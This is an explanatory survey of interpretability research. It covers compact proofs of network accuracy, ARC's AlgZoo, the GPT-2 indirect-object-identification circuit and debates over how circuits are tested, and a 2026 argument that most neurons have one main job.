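| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 networks) |
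|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2^21, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, so the falling percentages reflect the proofs. A proof loses accuracy when it combines worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number, which determines which part adds 10 to the right answer's lead and which adds 0. The lead is always 10, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0. One remedy is to calculate the second part's average contribution for each value of the shared number, and move that average into the first part before looking for worst cases. This recovers the full 10 in the example.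 In the real proofs, it accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

An explanation can be graded by its proof's length and tightness, meaning how close b comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats tightness as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and shortness as a measure of its simplicity, and notes a trade-off between the two. Gross and colleagues found some support for treating tightness as a measure of accuracy. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

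The theorem covers only the share of right answers when all sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63 are equally likely. It doesn't cover sequences of five numbers, and a bound of 95.31% allows mistakes on up to about 787,000 sequences. It also doesn't prove that the explanation is true, since trying every sequence proves a stronger result without any explanation. The method extends to other sets of inputs and to any formally defined measure of performance, but nobody has defined such a measure for the goals of a large language model.

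### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to scaling this up is the part of a network that looks like noise. In the attention weights of the 151 networks, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so dropping the rest does little damage. But those weights are the product of four tables of numbers, and a shorter proof would simplify each table before multiplying them, which leaves a small error each time. When Gross and colleagues assumed that the four errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful.

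Suppose 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random. Their sum is typically around 10 in size, because most of them cancel, but in the worst case it is 100. To rule that out, a proof must establish why the errors can't all have the same sign, and it isn't enough that they look random. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. This could be a serious problem for large models, which have many more layers in which such errors could build up. One option is to give up worst-case proof and argue instead about how errors typically combine.

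### Using proofs to choose between explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to a disagreement about how networks learn to combine reorderings of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings, the networks output the one that results from applying one after the other. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how networks do this. Wu and colleagues proposed a third that included observations from both. In their account, the weights contain a set of points that each reordering rearranges, as reorderings of four objects can rearrange the corners of a tetrahedron.

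To test an explanation, researchers build an idealised network that follows it perfectly, then calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 6 points in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right. Because of the symmetry in the new explanation, one run of the idealised network covers every input.

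Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof based on one of the earlier explanations could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. The proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For roughly half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. They examined those networks and found that many did depart from the explanation, for instance because some of the required neurons were missing. A test based on average behaviour could easily have missed this.

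Interventions had supported the earlier explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network where that explanation could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. In this case, interventions were better at refuting an explanation than at confirming it. Proofs are weaker at refuting. A tight bound strongly supports an explanation, but a bound of 0% may only mean that someone turned a decent explanation into a poor proof.

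### Attempts on larger networks

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses tools from formal verification, a branch of computer science that proves properties of software, to find circuits in image models. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out a behaviour. The paper's algorithms guarantee that the circuit agrees with the full model for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of one picture. Ordinary methods for finding circuits check only sample inputs.

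Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended this to language models with up to two billion weights. They studied sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins, which are trained to imitate part of a model in a more readable form. They proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the original when synonyms replace the words of a sentence. For GPT-2, the limits were loose and got looser in later layers. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut its limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence provably stayed among the most active.

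Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. Each guarantee also covers only one layer and inputs close to one sentence, because current verifiers can't handle a whole language model.

Other researchers make the explanation itself more exact. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a method that rewrites small transformers as short programs in a language designed to mirror how transformers compute. The method works on simple tasks, when the network can also handle inputs longer than those it was trained on.

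### AlgZoo: tiny networks that resist explanation

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the compact proofs project, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

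ARC's test is less strict than requiring a proof. To pass, a method must estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as closely as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. The estimate may be too high or too low, so calculating it doesn't require assuming that all the errors combine in the worst way.

The networks ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. Its possible inputs form a plane, which divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the network compares a multiple of the first number with a multiple of the second. In four wedges the comparison is always right. In the other two, the multiples match to about one part in 2,000, which leaves a thin sliver of inputs where the answer is wrong.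 The size of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by random testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. For this network, the explanation relies on facts about the weights that would hold by chance about once in 2^40 tries, or 40 bits of surprise. Training plausibly needed about that much selection to find the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood. However, checking wedges one by one soon becomes impractical, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the list's length.

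The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last, and another tracks how much the latest step raised that maximum. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC used the parts it understood to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it has 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. ARC said that an estimate matching random testing on the trained network would be a major research breakthrough.

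## The circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2

Researchers can't yet prove much about how a network trained on ordinary text behaves, so they rely mainly on interventions. Their most studied example is how GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

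Wang, Variengien and colleagues published an explanation of this behaviour in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence, they took the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, here called the lead. Across 100,000 sentences, the lead averaged 3.56. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

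The task is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study when GPT-2 gets the name wrong. The circuit is so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main parts, although it wrongly credited Anthropic with the work in the answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). An AI system that appears to discover this circuit may therefore be recalling it from its training data.

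### From the second "John" to "Mary"

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues attribute the task to 26 of them, in seven groups. Together, these 26 heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information in two steps. An earlier head first stores, at the word "went", that the previous word was "John". The induction heads at the second "John" then match that record.

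The model makes its prediction at the last word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from there to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads recorded. Part of this information identifies the name to avoid, but the larger part identifies that name's position, roughly "not the second name in the sentence".

Three name mover heads then attend from "to" back to the names, and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. Because of the S-inhibition signal, the right name, "Mary", gets 59% of their attention on average, and so gets the higher score. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. Eight backup name movers do the job of the three regular ones, but mostly only when researchers remove those three.

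Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, such as the one leading directly to the final scores. They also checked that the name movers copy names in general. When they passed a name through a name mover's copying weights alone, it was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

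Other parts of the account have less support. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also did not work out what the neurons do, although removing all the neurons after the first layer makes the model fail at the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers test a circuit by switching off the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues left the neurons running but replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, including that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name appears twice.

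Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own matches the full model. The usual measure is the share of the lead that the circuit recovers:

recovered performance = 100% × (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) / (full model's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name).

If the full model gives "Mary" a score of 15 and "John" 11, Mary's lead is 4. If the circuit gives them 14 and 11, the lead is 3, so the circuit recovers 75% of the model's lead. Over all the test sentences, the lead averaged 3.56 in the model and 3.10 in the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87%.

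Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which produces a lead of 4 without the other, and a circuit includes only one copy. The circuit is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's lead falls to 0 and the model's stays at 4. Writing F for the average lead, C for the circuit and M for the model, completeness requires that

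|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

GPT-2 has spare parts of this kind. Removing all three name movers cut the lead by only 5%, because backup name movers took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

The 26 heads can form about 67 million different sets, so the completeness tests covered only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. A search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's lead. The circuit therefore failed the hardest completeness test, and the sets of heads that made it fail usually had no obvious meaning.

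Minimality requires every part of the circuit to be necessary. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the lead by at least 1% of its value in the original model.

They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

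The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", and GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

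### How the score depends on the way parts are removed

The figure of 87% comes from one way of switching off the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied the test. The score fell when they replaced activations outside the circuit with values from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they made the replacements at every word instead of only at the words the circuit specifies. The score rose when they cut individual connections between heads instead of replacing a head's whole output.

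The proposed circuit consists of particular connections at particular words. The version of the test that best matches this description gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other versions gave some scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gives substantially higher scores.

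Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. This happens when the full model's lead is close to zero, since a circuit with a lead of 2 recovers 20,000% of a lead of 0.01. The average can therefore be near 100% even if the circuit and the model disagree on many sentences. Reporting the spread and the worst cases would make these disagreements visible and take little extra work.

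The choice of what to insert is harder to settle, because different choices test different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. It reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the network, but inserting the value from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on which test researchers use.

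Earlier researchers had counted that connection as part of the correct circuit, but they tested three search algorithms that used replacement values from other inputs, so all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to run the algorithms, and had each algorithm judge individual connections, all three algorithms found the correct circuit exactly.

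Researchers face the same choice with GPT-2. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences leaves out the mechanism that decides a name should come next, while setting activations to zero includes it. The test is well defined once researchers state whether they want to explain that mechanism too, but they can't use a test to make that choice.

### Causal scrubbing

Keeping a set of heads and measuring the output does not check whether each head does what it is supposed to do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, proposed a stricter procedure. Researchers write their explanation as a small diagram of variables and say which part of the network computes each one. They then replace activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

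For example, suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. Then their output should be interchangeable with their output on "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", because the repeated name comes second in both sentences. For parts that are irrelevant under the explanation, the procedure substitutes activations from any sentence. It repeats these substitutions for the inputs of each part, back to the start of the network, and then measures how much performance has dropped. Since Wang and colleagues found that the signal also identifies the name itself, testing this claim should reduce the model's lead.

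Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activations with real ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages. The claim in an explanation is usually that a part carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without it. Averaging can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use.

Redwood Research tried the procedure on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, and on induction heads in a two-layer language model. The procedure can catch wrong claims that a plain faithfulness score would miss. But it only checks whether inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent are equivalent for the network, and Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong explanations can pass. Miller and colleagues point out that a full test has to follow every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows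 exponentially with the number of layers.

### When patching creates the effect it seems to find

The S-inhibition signal has to pass through the residual stream to reach the name movers. Researchers can use distributed alignment search to look for the single direction that carries it. This method trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. To patch along a direction, they change only the activation's component in that direction.

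Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that this can succeed with a direction that the model does not use. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and then outputs

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x.

Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

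An input of 1 produces the internal numbers (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the second set into the first along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The first number differs by 4 between the inputs, and the patch spreads this difference over the first two numbers, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number would have produced the same output, although this patch left that number unchanged.

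The same effect is possible in GPT-2. Each layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons cannot change the output. Makelov and colleagues searched for the position signal among the neurons of layer 8 (counting from zero) and in the residual stream just after them. Wang and colleagues had found those neurons unimportant. The table shows how much of the right name's lead each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

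| What the patch changes | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, where the "disconnected part" is whatever the name movers cannot read, all three patches give consistent results. Among the neurons, patching one direction seems to have a large effect, but patching all of them slightly strengthens the right answer. Researchers can easily check for this mismatch, which is a warning sign. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a successful patch does not show that the layer learned anything during training.

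Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to the direction that carries the signal in the three-number network. After they removed the direction's disconnected part, patching in 5 gave an output of only 1.8, so a correct direction failed the test.

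This counterexample, however, depends on leaving the direction shorter after part of it is removed. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one. Rescaling what remains to that length gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. But only one direction in this network affects its output, so the misleading direction then passes too, and the example is too small to settle the question.

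The reply's stronger argument is that the effect is small. Patching the neurons removed 46.7% of the lead but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the lead by half is significant even if changing it alone rarely changes the answer.

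The two teams agree on where the signal is. Wu, Geiger and colleagues found that a direction in the residual stream switched the answer as predicted about 70% of the time, while one among the neurons did so 4% of the time. They also found that the two S-inhibition heads in layer 8 together reached less than 20%, and that the signal appeared fully only when nearly all the layer's heads were included. The original account of the circuit therefore probably divided the work too neatly among the heads.

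### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Algorithms now search for circuits, usually for ones with high faithfulness. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. Their paper, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, covers four tasks with published circuits, including IOI, and ten tasks on small models whose mechanisms are known.

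They started from each known circuit and swapped anywhere from one part to 75% of its parts for parts outside it, so each candidate was the same size as the original. The IOI circuit had 963 connections. They measured each candidate's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the candidate gave the full model's answer while the rest of the network received values from other prompts. A pair of candidates counts as misranked if the more faithful one gives the full model's answer less often.

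The results for IOI depend on what replaces the rest of the model when faithfulness is measured:

| Replacement | Pairs of candidates misranked | Average loss of agreement in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another prompt | 6.1% | 2.75 points |
| Averages | 24.7% | 6.27 points |
| Zeros | 19.5% | 14.99 points |

In another GPT-2 task, where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, scores based on zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

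Geng and colleagues then ran four automatic search methods. With values from other prompts as replacements, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs each method found on the four language-model tasks. Choosing the better-scoring member of a misranked pair lowered agreement by only one or two points on average. Each point is one of 100 test prompts, so some of these misrankings may be noise. In the experiment with swapped parts, though, the same choice lowered agreement by at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs for this type of replacement on the same four tasks.

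Their explanation is that a circuit's parts depend on signals from outside it, so when researchers replace those signals, a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals, without changing the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 pairs, on new prompts as well. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

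This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the problem, but it doesn't provide a better way to score circuits, because a restored signal can give a circuit information that it would not have computed itself. Geng and colleagues also note that matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the same mechanism.

Their result also matters for benchmarks. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on shared tasks. One half measures how well a method locates the components and connections behind a behaviour. The other half measures how well it locates a variable, such as the position of the repeated name, inside an activation. For circuits in ordinary language models, MIB scores methods by faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, so it can rank methods wrongly if faithfulness misranks their circuits.

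### When several explanations fit the same network

Many of these tests are based on causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network well if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) uses this idea to describe patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and other methods in the same terms, and allows for degrees of faithfulness.

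For IOI, the algorithm could have a single variable for whether the repeated name comes first or second. Flipping it changes the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "John". Researchers patch the matching part of GPT-2 and count how often the model's answer changes the same way. The 70% and 4% figures in the reply to Makelov and colleagues are scores of this kind. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers must choose which matches to test and can miss the real structure if they choose badly.

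A deeper problem is that more than one explanation can pass the same tests. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so only the network's internal steps could distinguish them.

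In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied very small networks trained on logical functions, for which they could list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm matched its internal states under intervention, and a single algorithm could match in several places.

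Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. As long as the activations still contain the whole sentence, a powerful enough mapping can calculate which name is repeated, even if the network never does. In one experiment, language models with random weights matched an IOI algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task.

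A comparison with random networks exposes that failure. Limiting researchers to simple mappings, such as single directions, also rules out most of these empty matches, but it could rule out a correct explanation if the network stores the variable in a more complicated way. Researchers can't determine how complicated a mapping may be from experiments on GPT-2 alone, because the limit depends partly on what should count as an explanation.

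More interventions can rule out some of the competing explanations. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention that researchers can carry out, it may not matter which is right, but it does matter if they disagree about untested inputs. Wang and colleagues built and scored their circuit on 15 sentence templates. Even in GPT-2 medium, the next larger version of the model, some of the heads that most directly affect the answer do not attend to the two names.

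## The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Researchers can describe the job of each group of heads in GPT-2's name circuit in one sentence, but they could not do the same for many single neurons. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (2020) described it as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) used 4e:55 as one of its examples when it argued that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

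Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread this neuron, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. If so, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as explaining a neuron.

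### Six concepts on four neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Suppose a network has four neurons and has to recognise six things. Four neurons make six pairs, so the network can switch on a different pair for each thing. In the next layer, a detector for each thing adds the values of the two neurons in its pair, subtracts 1, and turns any negative result into zero.

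| Concept | Its neurons | Detector's value for a cat | Detector's value for a cat and a car together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | A and B | 1 | 2 |
| Car | A and C | 0 | 2 |
| Piano | A and D | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | B and C | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | B and D | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | C and D | 0 | 0 |

A cat sets A and B to 1, and only the cat detector responds. Each of the other five concepts also triggers only its own detector when it appears alone. A cat and a car together set A to 2 and both B and C to 1, so the piano and bread detectors respond too, even though neither is present. The network can tolerate such errors if the concepts rarely appear together. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons, and 100 neurons make 4,950 pairs.

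Neuron A responds to cats, cars and pianos, which are unrelated. The network would work just as well if A responded to chess instead of cats and another neuron responded to cats instead of chess, so a researcher learns very little by studying A alone. This is why much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to recover the separate concepts from many neurons at once.

Finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though. The toy network also needs detectors that read the pairs, and without them the mixing would serve no purpose. The things a neuron responds to may also have something in common that nobody has noticed.

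### GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron, along with its value at every token, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then used only the label to guess the neuron's values in other passages. The label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real values.

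A score of 0.7 means the guesses account for about half the variation in the real values, since 0.7² is 0.49. About 1.7% of the neurons had a label that scored above 0.7 when the test included passages that strongly activated the neuron, compared with only 0.2% on randomly chosen passages alone. In the same year, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which, according to Cammarata, meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

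In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested some of GPT-4's labels and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. They first checked whether a neuron responded to everything its label described and to nothing else. A neuron labelled "Canada", for example, should respond to "Ottawa is its capital" if the text is about Canada, and should ignore a sentence about France. They then intervened on the neurons to see whether the model used them for the concept in the label. Inserting the "Canada" neuron's value into a prompt about France should move the model's answers towards Canada.

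A label can score poorly because the neuron really is a mixture, because GPT-4 saw too few passages to notice what they share, or because the label was right but GPT-4 could not use it to make accurate guesses. The 2023 results could not separate these causes, so they were weaker evidence for superposition than they seemed.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

Cammarata had seen the images that most activate neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, he describes looking at them again, asking what single thing they might show, and deciding almost at once that it was a V shape, like the pointed outline of a cat's face. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its value. Hindustan Times' *AI models may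 not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face does not.

"V shapes" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it covers images that contain neither and can be used to predict which animals should not activate the neuron. But Cammarata chose it after seeing the images. A stricter test would use new pictures, including V shapes that have nothing to do with animals or vehicles, such as an open book seen from one end. If the neuron did not respond to most of those, the explanation would have to include being a cat or a car. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape connects them.

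The evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 also included a circuit. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found that a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons, much as the cat in the toy network spreads over A and B. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This removes the best-known example of superposition in an image model, but it doesn't show that other networks never use superposition.

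Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the original model's last layer. In the new version, with the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the small versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This is stronger evidence than a new label for one neuron, because the two theories predict different results.

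### How a neuron gets from "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata thinks that most of the remaining polysemantic neurons result from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern, then to related patterns, and then to patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is clear from the neuron's training history, but someone who saw only the trained network might call the mixture arbitrary.

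In another example quoted by thezvi, a neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to Bengali text and to web addresses encoded in Base64, which represents data as strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

Superposition allows a neuron to respond to unrelated things as long as they rarely appear together, whereas recursive generalization predicts that each thing is related to another and that these links form in order during training. Researchers can test this prediction by recording the same neuron at different points in training. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

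The risk is that almost any two things are related somehow. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and turns out to detect things manufactured in Italy. That would be a real discovery if the neuron also responded to untested Italian products but did not respond to the same products from elsewhere. Without such a test, "made in Italy" might be only a clever way to connect four unrelated things.

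### What "one main job" means

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. Another 7% or so do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Neurons in newer models can take negative as well as positive values, and a pole is one of these two sides. A neuron that went positive for Germany and negative for cooking would therefore count as two poles with one job each, even though it responds to two unrelated things.

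The 90% also depends on which activations are considered too weak to count. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. Another responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts the weaker responses as offshoots of one job. When he examined small samples more closely, using only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The audit can also make a neuron seem more mixed than it is. Its software assigned the *Titanic* neuron some unrelated jobs because it examined only earlier words, and so missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

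He is wary of the figure and says he included it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. He sets no fixed rule for what counts as one thing, and thinks little in interpretability depends on it.

The 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 come from different models and different tests, so, as Mowshowitz points out, they don't show progress on one scale. *Hindustan Times* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, though chance alone could move that figure by about four percentage points either way. But the 70% counts neurons judged to have one main meaning, while the 1.7% counted neurons whose labels predicted their values well. Both figures could be right, because a neuron might have a single meaning that is hard to put into words, or a clear label that doesn't predict how strongly it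 will respond.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Cammarata partly answers this in a passage of the essay quoted by Hyperdimensional, where he compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. He thinks what a neuron lets through and keeps out matters more than whether it has one meaning. This makes the 90% less important to his argument, but it also means that a short label such as "Titanic" only begins to explain a neuron.

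### Labelling what a neuron adds

Most labels describe what activates a neuron. A study from Anthropic's fellowship program, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked instead at the fixed pattern each neuron adds to the residual stream.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases. An automatically generated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

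This gives a more precise meaning to "one job" than Cammarata's audit does, and researchers can test it by switching the neuron off. A full account must also describe what activates the neuron, because knowing that a neuron adds "John" is not enough to predict that a question about password cracking will activate it.

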